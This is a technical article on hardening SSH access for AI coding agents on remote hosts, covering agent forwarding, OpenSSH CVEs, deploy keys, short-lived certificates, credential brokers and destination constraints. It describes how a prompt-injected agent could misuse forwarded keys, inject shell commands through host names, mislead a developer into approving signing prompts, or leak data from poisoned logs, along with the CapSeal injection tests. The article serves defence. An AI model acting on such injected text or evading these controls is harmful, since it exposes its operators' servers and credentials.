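OpenSSH (2025) announced in version 10.0 that its `DisableForwarding` setting had been failing to turn off agent forwarding and graphical display forwarding. The flaw, CVE-2025-32728, had existed for more than eight years. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32728* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the affected versions as 7.4 up to, but not including, 10.0.

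The entry rates the flaw as medium, 4.3 out of 10. That seems fair, since the bug exposes nothing unless the client requests forwarding, which it doesn't do by default. The flaw matters most where an administrator relied on the setting to override careless client configurations. Tenable's hardening check, *4.2.8 Ensure sshd DisableForwarding is enabled*, recommends the setting partly because root can use a forwarded SSH agent. Anyone who followed that advice on an affected version, and did nothing more, left agent forwarding available.

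A server with an older OpenSSH version number may already have the fix, because Linux distributions often add security fixes to older versions. Debian's *CVE-2025-32728*, for example, lists the fix in packages still numbered 9.2. Where an upgrade has to wait, Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32728* recommends setting `AllowAgentForwarding no` and `X11Forwarding no` explicitly. These lines are worth keeping after the upgrade too, because `DisableForwarding` turned out to be incomplete twice in 15 months. The second gap, which OpenSSH (2026) fixed in version 10.4 in July 2026, was that `DisableForwarding` didn't override a setting that permits network tunnels. That setting is off by default and doesn't expose the SSH agent.

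Administrators can print the server's settings with `sshd -G`. Since version 10.4 the output has used mixed case, so a script that searches for lower-case `allowagentforwarding` will miss the line. The output shows the configured settings, so it would have looked correct even on an affected version. Repeating the earlier check with `ssh -A` and a test key gives better evidence.

### When an AI agent writes the ssh command

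An AI agent on the laptop may choose the bastion and the destination itself, perhaps from a ticket or a project's documentation. This allows an attack on the laptop that doesn't depend on forwarding. To make a jump, the SSH client runs a second SSH client through the user's shell. If the bastion's name contains a semicolon followed by a command, the shell may run that command on the laptop, where the attacker could use the local SSH agent directly.

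Since version 10.3, OpenSSH has checked user and host names given with `-J` or `-oProxyJump` on the command line. Its release notes call exposing these options to hostile input "a terrible idea to begin with". OpenBSD's *proxyjump.sh* (2026) tests that the client rejects nine names containing characters such as semicolons, quotation marks and backticks. Debian (2026) added the same check to its older 9.2 packages in May.

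The check doesn't apply to configuration files, where the same test requires the client to accept the special characters, so an AI agent that writes a hostile name into `~/.ssh/config` bypasses it. The check also runs only after the SSH client has received the name. AI agents often write a whole command as text and pass it to a shell, and if the name isn't properly quoted, the shell will act on the semicolon before `ssh` starts.

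OpenSSH 10.6 refuses user names on the command line that contain a dollar sign or a backslash, because a name from an untrusted source could reach a shell through ProxyCommand or a `Match exec` rule, according to Help Net Security's *OpenSSH 10.6 enables a post-quantum signature algorithm, so experimental keys need replacing* (2026).

In April 2026, a user of the oss-security mailing list asked whether it was enough to filter names down to letters, digits and a few safe symbols before they reach `ssh`. Miller (2026), in *Re*, answered only "Probably", because OpenSSH can't know which shell someone uses or what their configuration does with the characters. The same user suggested running these commands without a shell. Miller replied the next day that this would be quite a loss, because people use shell features in `Match exec` and `LocalCommand`.

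It is safer not to let the AI agent compose these arguments. The developer can write the permitted hosts into the configuration and give the AI agent a small program that accepts only exact names from that list and no other options. This guards against hostile text in a name, but it doesn't restrict an AI agent that has a general shell under the developer's account, because that agent can run `ssh` directly with any options.

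### From 31 destinations to none

After these changes, the developer repeats the earlier test logins from the work host. Every one of them fails, because there is no SSH agent to sign:

| Onward destination | Reachable with forwarding on | Reachable with ProxyJump and forwarding off |
|---|---|---|
| Git server | 1 | 0 |
| Production hosts | 30 | 0 |
| **Total** | **31** | **0** |

The count of zero includes only logins through the developer's SSH agent, not logins with key files or tokens stored on the work host. Remote-SSH also still exposes the laptop.

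With forwarding off, the AI agent can still edit code and run tests, but it also can't use the developer's key to fetch from or push to the Git server, the one destination it needed. The developer should mention this in the agent's instructions, so that it is less likely to look for other credentials.

For occasional work, the developer can instead use Git on the laptop to fetch the AI agent's commits from the work host through the bastion, review them, and push them to the Git server. Every login then starts on the laptop, so the work host needs no Git credential. This is slow if the AI agent pushes many times a day, and it doesn't work overnight when the laptop is closed. An AI agent that has to push unattended needs its own credential.

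## Giving the AI agent its own keys or short-lived certificates

An AI agent that pushes code unattended usually authenticates with a key stored on the work host. This seems less secure than SSH agent forwarding, which is meant to keep private keys off remote machines.

Nobody can copy a forwarded key from the work host, but the key opens everything its owner can open, which is 31 machines in the running example. The developer can limit a key stored among the AI agent's files to opening one thing, but anyone who can read those files can copy the key and use it at any time until someone removes it from the server that accepts it.

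For an AI agent, a stored key limited to one repository is usually a better choice than a forwarded SSH agent holding a broad key. A hijacker can't copy the forwarded key, but a few seconds of access are enough to install their own keys on the production hosts. A thief who copies the stored key keeps access for longer, but only to that repository.

Attackers steal stored credentials on a large scale. In 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, according to GitGuardian figures that Ganesan cites. The malicious code ran AI command-line tools it found on those machines to search for secrets. It is prudent to assume that a key on the work host will eventually leak, and to judge the risk by what the key gives access to.

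### Signing without seeing the key

An AI agent can also log in without being able to read any key if an SSH agent signs for it. *Giving coding agents ssh access without disclosing secrets* recommends this. The user starts `ssh-agent`, loads a key and then launches the AI agent, which inherits `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`. The user stops `ssh-agent` when the work is done. According to the post, this ends all access, so the key doesn't need to be replaced.

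The post is right that pasting a private key into a prompt, or letting the model read one from a file, is a serious danger, because the key can end up in chat histories, in logs and with the company that runs the model. If an SSH agent holds the key instead, the model receives only signatures.

The worked example is less convincing because it loads `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, the usual file for a person's main key. The AI agent can then log in wherever that person can. The post describes the access as limited in time, mechanism and operation, but none of these limits restricts which hosts the agent can reach. Stopping `ssh-agent` does not close open sessions or remove newly installed keys.

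The post concedes that every process under the user's account has the same access to the socket. For cautious users, it suggests a sandbox whose own SSH agent holds keys of limited scope, read-only keys for single repositories, or short-lived certificates. Most of the protection comes from limiting what these credentials can do and how long they last. Keeping a narrow key in an SSH agent also makes it hard to copy, but if the key is broad, the AI agent has the same power as it would with forwarding.

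With this arrangement, someone must load the key again each time an unattended work host restarts. If a script loads it from a file that the AI agent can read, the key is no longer protected against copying.

Secure hardware would solve the copying problem more thoroughly because it can keep a key from leaving the machine. In Ganesan's design, which he has not yet built, a program outside the AI agent's account keeps the keys in a security chip and signs only for processes it started. But he acknowledges that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which process asked for a signature. The chip cannot verify that a request is legitimate, so ordinary software has to check the requester, and an attacker with administrator rights can defeat that check.

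### A separate account and a key for each host

The administrator first gives the AI agent its own account on the work host, without `sudo` or membership of the `docker` group. Nobody should log in to that account with agent forwarding on. Running `ssh-keygen` under the new account creates the AI agent's key pair there, so only the public key leaves the machine.

Each work host should have its own key. The administrator can then remove a compromised host's key without stopping the AI agents on other hosts, and can tell from the server's log which host's key was used for each login. A shared key would save some typing during setup but make it harder to cut off one host or trace a login.

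In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules out letting an AI agent borrow a person's login, because the logs then can't distinguish the two and the agent gets all of the person's access. For a task done on one person's behalf, he would have each request carry both identities and would allow only what both the person and the agent are permitted to do. An ordinary SSH key can't carry a second identity, so the comment on the key and the company's records have to show who is responsible for the key.

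A key for unattended use normally has no passphrase. A script could supply one, but if the AI agent can read the script, whoever steals the key can read it too.

### A deploy key for one repository

A deploy key is a public key that a Git service attaches to one repository instead of to a person's account. Whoever holds the matching private key can fetch from that repository and, if the owner permits it, push to it. The key doesn't give access to the owner's other repositories or to a shell on the Git server.

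In the running example, the developer creates the key under the AI agent's account on the work host, registers the public half for the project's repository, and adds a rule to that account's SSH configuration:

```
Host git.internal.example
    User git
    IdentityFile ~/.ssh/project_deploy
    IdentityAgent none
```

The last line makes the client ignore any SSH agent. If someone logs in to the account with forwarding on, an ordinary `git fetch` still uses the deploy key, not that person's key. The line prevents only accidental use of that person's key, since the AI agent can override it on the command line.

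The AI agent can now log in to one machine instead of 31, and can use only one repository there. If the agent only ran tests, a read-only key would be enough, but the agent in the example also pushes its changes, so its key needs write access.

With write access, a thief or a misled model can push to any branch that the Git server doesn't protect. Thakker's policy lets an AI agent commit to its own branch but not push to protected branches, force-push or merge. He wants the version control system to enforce this, so that the rule holds even if the AI agent gets round its own restrictions. (His policy also lets it open pull requests, which an SSH key can't do. A person has to open them, or the AI agent needs a separate token.)

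If a build server automatically tests every branch, anyone who can push a branch can run code on that server, even with branch protection. The server may hold stronger credentials than the work host, so it should run unreviewed branches without access to secrets.

A deploy key also lets anyone who copies it download all the repository's code and history, including any passwords that developers committed and later deleted.

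### Limits in authorized_keys

On an ordinary server, the limits go in the account's list of accepted keys. Suppose the AI agent gets a second task, which is to read the service's log on one production host. The administrator creates an account called `logreader` there and puts this single line in its `authorized_keys` file. The address belongs to the work host:

```
restrict,from="10.0.5.20",command="/usr/local/bin/show-log",expiry-time="202612312359Z" ssh-ed25519 AAAA... ai-agent@work
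```

`show-log` is a small script that prints the last few hundred lines of the log. OpenBSD's manual page for the SSH server, *sshd*, describes what each option does. The gaps in the last column partly follow from those descriptions.

| Option | What it does | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| `restrict` | Turns off forwarding of ports, the SSH agent and the graphical display, as well as terminals and the user's start-up script | Commands, which run without a terminal |
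| `from` | Accepts the key only from the listed addresses or host names | Anyone who uses the key on the work host itself |
| `command` | Runs the given command, whatever the client asked for | Misuse of that command, or of a flaw in it |
| `expiry-time` | Refuses the key after the given time | Sessions that are already open |

Each option blocks something the other allows. A key with only `command` still permits port forwarding, so a thief could use the production host as a relay into the network without running anything there. `restrict` disables forwarding but lets the thief run any command the account may run. It also includes any restriction that OpenSSH adds to these files in future.

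The `from` option helps most against a copied key. OpenBSD explains that an intruder with a stolen key could otherwise log in from anywhere in the world, but with `from` set would also have to compromise name servers or routers. The option doesn't stop a compromised tool that runs beside the AI agent, because that tool already connects from an allowed address.

A forced command needs careful writing because the server passes it the client's original request in the variable `SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND`. A script that ignores the variable is safest. If the script instead takes a file name from it and hands that to a shell, a crafted name may let the client run other commands. Even a perfect `show-log` returns text that outsiders may have influenced, such as the names of pages they requested, so the log can bring a prompt injection back to the work host.

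The limits also depend on who can edit `authorized_keys`. An AI agent that gets a shell on the server can normally add a second line with no options. An old, unrestricted copy of the same public key has the same effect. The administrator should check `authorized_keys2` too, which OpenBSD still lists as a default location, and keep both files where only root can write.

This works well for one host. If the AI agents on four work hosts each needed the logs from all 30 production hosts, the administrator would have to maintain 120 lines, and removing one work host would mean editing 30 files.

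### What a certificate adds

An SSH certificate moves most of that information from the servers to the key. It contains the user's public key, an identifier, a start and end time, a list of names called principals, optional restrictions, and the certificate authority's signature (Tokarev, 2026, *SplitSSHell*). Each server stores the authority's public key once and accepts certificates the authority has signed. The certificate is not a secret, because the user still needs the private key to log in.

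The program that signs certificates in OpenSSH is `ssh-keygen`, as the protocol document that FreeBSD distributes explains. With the syntax in OpenBSD's *ssh-keygen*, a certificate for the log task could come from this command, which someone runs on a separate machine that holds the authority's key:

```
ssh-keygen -s user_ca -I work1-job4127 -n logreader -V +15m \
    -O clear -O source-address=10.0.5.20 \
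    -O force-command=/usr/local/bin/show-log job4127.pub
```

- `-s` names the file with the authority's private key.
- `-I` sets the identifier, which the server writes to its log at login. Here it gives the work host and the job.
- `-n` lists the principals.
- `-V` makes the certificate valid for 15 minutes from now.
- `-O clear` removes the permissions that `ssh-keygen` grants by default, including the one for agent forwarding. If the AI agent later connects with `ssh -A`, the production host refuses to create a forwarded socket.
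- The other two options set the source address and the forced command, as `from` and `command` do in `authorized_keys`.

The certificate contains no list of servers. With the simplest server setting, `TrustedUserCAKeys`, a server checks that one of the certificate's principals matches the account name, so this certificate would give access to the `logreader` account on every production host that has one. To restrict it to a single host, the administrator can use a principal such as `logs-prod07` and list that name only in that host's principals file.

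A server can also trust the authority through a line in `authorized_keys` that begins with `cert-authority`. If both the line and the certificate contain restrictions, the server applies the stricter combination. If both specify a forced command, the server refuses the certificate unless the two commands are identical.

Git services differ in whether they accept certificates. GitHub supports them in its enterprise product. Tokarev names that product, Netflix's BLESS, Uber's USSHCA and HashiCorp's Vault as public examples of certificate systems for large fleets. These examples show that big companies chose this design, but not how well it has worked or what it costs to run. For one AI agent and one repository, a deploy key is much less trouble than certificates.

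### A 15-minute certificate, minute by minute

Suppose the authority issues the certificate at 10:00 and the AI agent loads it into an SSH agent on the work host with `ssh-add`:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The certificate becomes valid, and logins to `logreader` work |
| 10:14 | The AI agent, or a hijacker, opens a session on a production host |
| 10:15 | The certificate expires, and servers refuse new logins with it |
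| About 10:20 | The SSH agent removes the certificate |
| 11:00 | The session from 10:14 can still be open |

The removal at 10:20 requires OpenSSH 10.1 or later, where `ssh-add` tells the SSH agent to delete a certificate five minutes after it expires, unless the user adds the `-N` option. With an older version, the certificate stays in the SSH agent until someone removes it. This makes little practical difference, because the servers stop accepting the certificate at 10:15 in either case.

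Expiry only prevents new logins with the certificate. A hijacker who used it to get a shell at 10:14 could install a key that never expires within a minute. The forced command in the example prevents this, so the certificate needs both a short validity period and a narrow command.

The servers' clocks matter too. A production host whose clock is ten minutes slow will accept the certificate until 10:25 by everyone else's time.

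The 15-minute lifetime does limit how long a thief can use stolen credentials. A thief who copies the private key and certificate at a random moment has seven and a half minutes left on average to log in, and has to do it from the work host's address. This limit works only if each certificate comes with a new key pair. If the AI agent keeps the same private key and only renews the certificate, a thief who already has the key needs only a copy of the next certificate, which people rarely protect because it isn't secret.

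A short validity period protects much less against a hijacker who is already on the work host. At the earlier estimate of two seconds per login, the hijacker could log in 450 times in 15 minutes.

### Whoever can renew holds a lasting credential

An AI agent that needs access around the clock uses 96 of these certificates a day, so nobody will approve each one by hand. The work host needs a way to get the next certificate automatically, such as a token for the authority's signing service. Anyone who steals that token can request certificates for as long as it works. Thakker calls a refresh token in the same environment as the AI agent "a long-lived secret by another name", and that description also fits a token for the signing service.

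A scheduler on another machine can start each job, connect to the work host, collect the job's new public key and deliver a certificate for it. The work host then holds no credentials for requesting certificates. An intruder who stays on that host can use each certificate as it arrives, but can't request one between jobs or for a different account.

If the work host has to request its own certificates, the signing service should accept requests only from that host's address, and only for accounts on a fixed list. Thakker suggests tying a short-lived token to the machine or container that requested it, so that a copy is useless elsewhere. The renewal credential should be tied to the machine or container in the same way, since an attacker would gain most by stealing it. A limit on the number of certificates per hour would also make an unusual burst of requests visible.

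### Protecting the authority

Anyone who can sign with the certificate authority's private key can get into every server that trusts the authority and sets no further limits, so that key should never be on the work host or in a forwarded SSH agent.

A company can reduce the damage by setting up a separate certificate authority for AI agents. The production hosts would trust this authority only for `logreader`, and the bastion would not trust it at all. A hardware device can stop an intruder from copying the authority's key, but the signing service must also check what it signs, because an intruder who can submit requests doesn't need the key.

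Before OpenSSH 10.3, a certificate with no principals matched every name if a server trusted the authority through a `cert-authority` line with a `principals` option. This was intentional, but an authority that left the list empty by mistake issued a certificate that worked for every user who trusted it this way. Since 10.3, an empty list matches nobody. The problem never affected authorities that servers trusted through `TrustedUserCAKeys`.

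The other change fixed a security flaw, CVE-2026-35414. A certificate stores each principal as a separate piece of text, in which a comma is an ordinary character. But on the same kind of `cert-authority` line, OpenSSH versions 5.6 to 10.2 split principals at commas. Someone with a certificate for the single principal `deploy,root` could therefore log in as root. Tokarev, who found the flaw, reported it on 28 March 2026, and OpenSSH released the fix five days later.

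The attacker needs a certificate authority that will sign a name containing a comma, and according to OpenSSH, typical authorities strongly constrain the names they sign. In Tokarev's realistic scenario, an intruder takes over a build job that is allowed to request certificates for `deploy` and requests one for a name with a comma instead. A hijacked AI agent with access to a signing service could make the same request. A service that signs only exact names from a fixed list would have blocked the attack even before anyone knew about the flaw.

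According to OpenSSH, one condition is that the `principals` option on the server lists more than one name. But Tokarev describes a successful login where the option listed only `root`, and the code he quotes supports him, so lines with a single name may not have been safe.

They also need to decide how urgent the fix is, but the published scores differ. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-35414* gives the flaw 4.8 out of 10 and also lists scores of 4.2 from cve.org and 8.1 from the United States' National Vulnerability Database, which raised its score after Tokarev asked it to reassess the impact. Red Hat argues that the risk to its products is limited because SSH certificates are off by default and it advises customers to permit logins only to accounts other than root. That is reasonable for most of its customers. But the higher score is the better guide for a company with the affected lines and a permissive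 authority, because the flaw could give an attacker root access to many of its machines.

Administrators can tell which case applies by searching the `authorized_keys` files for lines that contain both `cert-authority` and `principals=`. The version number alone may not show whether a system has the fix, because in May 2026 a Debian developer proposed adding it to packages still numbered 10.0.

### A broker that runs the command

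Deploy keys and certificates both leave the AI agent with something that can sign a login. A credential broker is a separate program that holds the credentials instead, receives requests from the AI agent and carries out the permitted ones itself.

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a prototype that handles SSH commands and web requests. They chose not to let the AI agent use a signing socket, because such a socket is a powerful channel and its misuse is hard to limit. For the log task, an SSH request would go through CapSeal like this:

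1. The AI agent opens a session with the broker over a local Unix socket. The broker asks the operating system which process is connecting, so the AI agent can't claim to be another program.
2. The AI agent requests permission for one kind of action. The request names the host, the account, the approved beginning of the command, the maximum number of arguments and the maximum size of the output.
3. The broker compares the request with its policy. It can grant it, refuse it or demand a further approval.
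4. If it grants the request, the AI agent receives a handle, a reference that works only in that session. To use the handle, the AI agent must send a sequence number, a random value and the time, which prevent anyone from replaying an old message.
5. The broker checks the limits again, compares the server's host key with the one on record, and logs in with a key the AI agent never sees. It forbids agent forwarding.
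6. The AI agent gets the output, and the broker adds an entry to a log that reveals later changes.

Because of the host-key check in step 5, the broker refuses to run the command if an attacker redirects the connection to another machine with the right name, whereas an AI agent might turn host-key checking off.

An approved command prefix needs as much care as a forced command. If the policy permits `cat` with one unrestricted argument, the AI agent can read every file the account can read.

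Jin and colleagues tested CapSeal against two systems that gave the AI agent its secrets directly. Scripted prompts tried to make each system reveal a credential or use it outside its permitted purpose:

| Test | Two systems with direct secrets | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Web API key revealed | 100% of runs | 0% |
| SSH key revealed | 0% | 0% |
| Unauthorised use, web or SSH | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate request completed | 100% | 100% |

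The result for web keys is clear. For SSH, the attacks never succeeded even against the systems without a broker, so the tests can't show that a broker helps. The true rate of unauthorised use could also be as high as 3.7% in any of the systems, given the statistical uncertainty.

CapSeal added little delay. Over a connection that was already open, a typical SSH command took 7.7 milliseconds with CapSeal and 7.5 without it. But the researchers tested CapSeal against a local SSH server, not remote hosts on a real network. They also exclude attackers with root on the AI agent's machine, since root can read the broker's memory or replace the program.

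### How a broker can be misused

A broker still acts on the AI agent's requests, which a prompt injection can change. Thakker warns that a proxy which attaches credentials to any request is a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker can trick into misusing its authority. In his view, a proxy concentrates an AI agent's authority instead of removing it. He recommends a separate identity for each AI agent, the fewest possible permissions and a list of allowed destinations.

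CapSeal avoids much of this criticism because it limits each permission to particular hosts and commands, but it can't check whether an approved action serves the user's purpose. If a poisoned file makes the AI agent copy customers' addresses from the production log into a public commit, CapSeal's broker receives a legitimate request to read the log, and the commit may not pass through the broker at all.

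Thakker also says that a vault on the same host as the AI agent only moves the secret. This is right if the broker and the AI agent both run under the developer's account, but if the broker runs under a different account and the AI agent can't get root, file permissions protect the key. His remarks are a practitioner's judgement, not measurements, but the same limits follow from the way CapSeal works.

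A small team can build a basic broker without new software. The administrator creates another account on the work host, here called `keeper`, which holds the key for `logreader`. One line in the configuration of `sudo` lets the AI agent's account run a single script as `keeper`:

```
aiagent ALL=(keeper) NOPASSWD: /usr/local/bin/prod-log ""
```

The empty quotation marks prevent the AI agent from passing arguments. The script contains the complete `ssh` command, including the host name and key file, and only root can change it. The AI agent can read the production log at any time, but it can't read the key or choose another host. If the production host also has the restricted line in `authorized_keys`, an intruder who gets root on the work host and copies the key from `keeper` can still only read the log.

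## Restricting an SSH agent that must still be forwarded

Some work on a remote host still needs a person's own key. A Git service may not offer deploy keys, or an administrator may have to use a host inside the network to run a tool that logs in to many machines at once. A reader of Edge's *Restricting SSH agent keys* (2022), an article on the Linux news site LWN, gave Ansible as an example. Miller, who recommends ProxyJump, conceded there that using it isn't always possible or convenient.

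In these cases, the developer can restrict what the forwarded SSH agent will do. The restrictions apply on the laptop, so an intruder with root on the work host can't simply switch them off. Some restrictions stop far more than others.

### A separate SSH agent with one key

The developer can forward a second SSH agent, as in the earlier check, but this time load it with only the key the work host needs. A hijacker then cannot use the developer's old keys for customers' networks or personal servers.

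In the running example this achieves nothing by itself, because the developer has only one key and it opens all 31 machines. The developer first has to create a new key and register it on the Git server alone. These commands load it into its own SSH agent:

```
ssh-agent -a ~/.ssh/git-only.sock
SSH_AUTH_SOCK=~/.ssh/git-only.sock ssh-add ~/.ssh/git_only
```

A rule in the laptop's SSH configuration then forwards that socket:

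```
Host work.internal.example
    ForwardAgent ~/.ssh/git-only.sock
```

The rule has to go above the general `ForwardAgent no` from the earlier configuration. The laptop still uses the main SSH agent to log in to the bastion and the work host.

*Safer SSH agent forwarding* gives a shorter recipe, a shell alias that starts a new SSH agent for a single connection:

```
alias assh="ssh-agent ssh -o AddKeysToAgent=confirm -o ForwardAgent=yes"
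```

The alias loads the key that the developer uses to log in to the work host, so it helps only if that key also gives access to the Git server and little else.

The protection a separate SSH agent provides depends entirely on which servers accept its key. If a colleague later adds the Git key to a production host, a hijacker can use it there, and the developer gets no warning on the laptop. Miller considered building OpenSSH's restrictions around several sockets with different keys, but rejected the design because it needed a lot of manual configuration and gave no cryptographic guarantee of where a key could be used.

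### A lifetime

With `ssh-add -t 10m`, the SSH agent deletes the key ten minutes after the developer loads it. This mainly helps with keys that people forget about. If the developer loads the key at the start of each of the week's ten logins, a forwarded socket exposes it for 1 hour 40 minutes a week instead of 7.5 hours. The reduction is greater when a shared connection stays open all day.

A ten-minute lifetime does little against a process already waiting on the work host, because the process needs only one minute to log in to all 30 production hosts and install lasting keys.

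### Confirmation of each use

A key loaded with `ssh-add -c` needs approval for every signature. The SSH agent uses a small program called `ssh-askpass` to display a prompt on the laptop, and signs only if the developer accepts. A hijacker can no longer work through the production hosts unnoticed, because each login needs its own approval. A prompt that appears when nothing should be using the key also warns the developer of a possible hijacking.

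Miller still calls confirmation "somewhat easy to phish". When he described the problem in 2022, the prompt could not show which server the signature was for or the path the request had taken. He expected later versions to show more about the path.

A hijacker can exploit this by racing a legitimate request. Suppose malicious code under the developer's account on the work host watches running processes. When `git fetch` starts, the code quickly sends its own signing request for a login to a production host. The laptop shows a prompt just when the developer expects one, and the developer accepts it. Git's request then brings up a second prompt, which the developer also accepts. The fetch works, so the only visible sign of the hijack is that two prompts appeared instead of one.

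An AI agent makes this easier. A developer who types `git fetch` knows when to expect a prompt, but an AI agent fetches whenever its task seems to require it and may retry several times. After a few days, many people would accept every prompt. A prompt-injected AI agent could also tell the developer in chat that it is about to fetch and needs approval.

1Password, a password manager with its own SSH agent, asks less often. Once the developer approves a key for a terminal or editor, every process under the same account on the remote host can use that key for the rest of the session. Other keys still need their own approval. As 1Password argues, this is safer than OpenSSH's default, which lets remote programs use every key without asking. However, a key loaded into OpenSSH's agent with `-c` is better protected than one already approved in 1Password. If the developer approves the AI agent's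 first fetch at 9:00, a hijacker under the same account can use the same key to log in to production at 9:01 without a prompt.

### A hardware key that needs a touch

A FIDO security key usually signs only when someone touches the device. This is stronger than an `ssh-askpass` prompt, which malware on the laptop might fake or accept, because software alone can't supply the touch.

However, a hijacker can also trick the user into approving the wrong request with a touch. In the comments under Edge's article, Miller describes an attacker who waits until the user does something that requires a touch, then gets their own request in first. The device blinks the same way for a production host as for the Git server.

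The touch requirement on a FIDO key is optional. OpenSSH 10.5 lets users turn it on or off for an existing key while changing the passphrase (OpenSSH, 2026). Requiring a touch also doesn't help if the same SSH agent holds an ordinary key that opens the same servers, because the hijacker will use that key instead.

Confirmation and touch both require someone at the laptop, so neither suits an AI agent that has to fetch unattended. They also don't restrict which hosts an approved request can log in to. A hijacker who gets a single touch can log in to a production host once and install a key there for later logins.

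### Destination constraints

A destination constraint names the servers at which, and through which, a key may be used. OpenSSH introduced these constraints in version 8.9 (2022). The developer sets them with `ssh-add -h`, in one of two forms:

- `host` permits a login from the laptop to that host.
- `host1>host2` permits a login to `host2` through an SSH agent forwarded to `host1`.

Either form can include an account name before the destination. The developer in the example connects to the work host with ProxyJump and loads the key like this:

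```
ssh-add -h bastion.example \
        -h work.internal.example \
        -h "work.internal.example>git@git.internal.example" \
        ~/.ssh/id_ed25519
```

The list has no entry for "bastion > work host", although every connection to the work host goes through the bastion. With ProxyJump, the laptop makes both logins, so the SSH agent treats both as local. Miller (2022) agreed with a user of OpenSSH's mailing list on this point in *Please help test recent changes*. In his reply to that message, Bern (2022) predicted that users who know they reach one host via another would write the constraint that way and then find that the login fails.

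A developer who still chains `ssh -A` from the bastion would need `bastion.example>work.internal.example` in place of the second line.

The command also stops the SSH agent from using this key for logins from the laptop to production. To allow those, the developer can add `-h "prod*.internal.example"`, if the production hosts' names match that pattern. Because this option contains no `>`, it permits logins from the laptop but not from the work host. However, `ssh-add` expands the wildcard only to hosts whose keys are already saved, and the developer's `known_hosts` file has only 12 of the 30 production hosts. The key would not work for the other 18 until the developer saves their host keys and loads the key again.

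A key whose constraints all lack a `>` can only be used from the local machine. Programs on a remote host can neither see nor use it, even if someone turns on forwarding by accident. This is a sensible way to load any key that a person never needs on a remote host.

### How the SSH agent checks the path and the destination

An ordinary signing request contains no server name, so the SSH agent needs extra information before it can apply a constraint. OpenSSH's *PROTOCOL.agent* specifies a message called session binding, which connects a session identifier with a server's host key. When the AI agent fetches code from the Git server, the check works like this:

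1. Git's SSH client on the work host opens the forwarded socket. The laptop's SSH client connects this to the SSH agent, but first sends a binding message for the work host. The message contains the work host's host key, the session identifier of the connection between the laptop and the work host, and the signature that the work host made over that identifier during the key exchange. A flag marks the binding as one for forwarding.
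2. The SSH agent verifies the signature. Only a machine with the work host's host key could have made it, so the SSH agent records the work host as the first hop.
3. The client on the work host completes a key exchange with the Git server and sends its own binding message, with the Git server's host key, the new session identifier and the Git server's signature. It marks this binding as one for a login. The SSH agent records the Git server and accepts no further bindings on this connection.
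4. The client requests the list of keys. The SSH agent includes only keys that the constraints permit along this path.
5. The client sends its signing request. It uses a variant of public-key login called host-bound authentication, in which the data to sign also include the Git server's host key.
6. The SSH agent reads the session identifier, the account name and the host key out of those data and compares them with the bindings it recorded. It then checks each hop against the constraints. The laptop may use the key at the work host, and the work host may use it for `git` at the Git server, so the SSH agent signs.

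The signed data repeats the host key from the binding messages so that the destination server can check it. Miller tried a design without this repetition, which didn't require updating servers. But an attacker who had the host key of one permitted server could sign a binding for a connection that really led to a different server, and the SSH agent would accept it. Now the real destination checks the signed data and finds another server's host key there.

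The table shows what a hijacker on the work host can try:

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Log in to a production host normally | The SSH agent refuses, because no constraint permits "work host > production" |
| Send an ordinary login request, without a host key | The SSH agent refuses it on a forwarded connection |
| Log in to the Git server as `root` | The SSH agent refuses, because the constraint names `git` |
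| Pass off a production host as the Git server | The binding fails without the Git server's signature |
| Do the same with a stolen copy of the Git server's host key | The SSH agent signs, but the production host rejects the login |
| Log in to the Git server as `git` | Succeeds |

### From 31 destinations to one

With the three constraints in place, the work host can use the developer's key at one machine instead of 31:

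| What a hijacker on the work host can reach | Unrestricted key | Constrained key |
|---|---|---|
| Production hosts | 30 | 0 |
| Git server | 1 | 1 |
| **Total machines** | **31** | **1** |
| Repositories on the Git server | All that the developer can open | All that the developer can open |

The last row doesn't change, because the SSH agent isn't told which repository the client is requesting. Every repository uses the account name `git`, and the client sends the repository's name only after the login. The hijacker can therefore download all the code the developer can read, and push wherever the developer can push. If a push to one of those repositories starts an automatic deployment, the hijacker may still get code onto the production hosts. A deploy key avoids this broad access because it works for only one repository.

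*Safer SSH agent forwarding* calls the protection from these constraints "quite limited" and advises readers to keep avoiding forwarding. The advice is good, but the judgement is too harsh for a setup like this one. Closing 30 production hosts to whatever runs on the work host would have made a trap like the one at Matrix.org much less useful to an attacker. "Quite limited" is about right for someone whose code is more sensitive than their servers.

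### A path is only as strong as its weakest host

A hijacker can't forge the final destination, because the signature works only at the server whose host key it covers. The SSH agent's record of the path is less reliable, because SSH clients on remote hosts report every hop after the first, and the hijacker may control those hosts.

An intruder on the work host can relay the forwarded socket to their own machine with `socat` and use the key from there, but only to log in to the Git server. Miller therefore suggests reading a constraint as permission to use a key *through* a host rather than *from* it.

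A compromised host can also replay old binding messages to make a path look longer than it is, because the SSH agent can't check whether a binding is fresh. Suppose the developer still chains `ssh -A`, and the constraints permit "bastion > work host" and "work host > Git server". An intruder on the bastion can replay an old binding for the work host, then log in to the Git server without going through the work host. With ProxyJump, the bastion has no forwarded socket, so an intruder there can't do this.

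Constraints can't specify the account on the intermediate host. When a user asked for this feature, Miller answered that the SSH agent has no trustworthy way to determine the account name. A constraint that permits "work host > Git server" therefore works equally for the developer, the AI agent and root, provided they can open the socket.

The first hop is normally trustworthy, because the laptop's own client reports it. But if the developer forwards the socket with a program that doesn't send binding messages, the SSH agent treats login attempts from the work host as local. A hijacker could then use the key at the 12 production hosts that the wildcard permits.

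### Host keys, server support and commit signing

When the developer loads the key, `ssh-add` checks the laptop's `known_hosts` files for the host key of every host named in the constraints. Bern pointed out that someone who connects onward from a remote host saves the onward servers' host keys there, but the constraints require them on the laptop. In the example, someone has to get the Git server's host key, preferably from the administrator, and add it to the laptop. The `-H` option makes `ssh-add` read a separate file, so a team could maintain one short list of verified keys.

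A wrong entry in that file is worse than a missing one, because if the laptop has an intruder's host key under the Git server's name, the constraint permits the intruder's server. The SSH agent identifies hosts only by their keys, so it can't distinguish two machines with the same host key, even if they use different ports. Machines can end up sharing a key when an administrator clones a server from an image.

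If the Git server changes its host key, the developer has to load their SSH key into the agent again. Host certificates make this much easier because the laptop then needs only the signing authority's public key.

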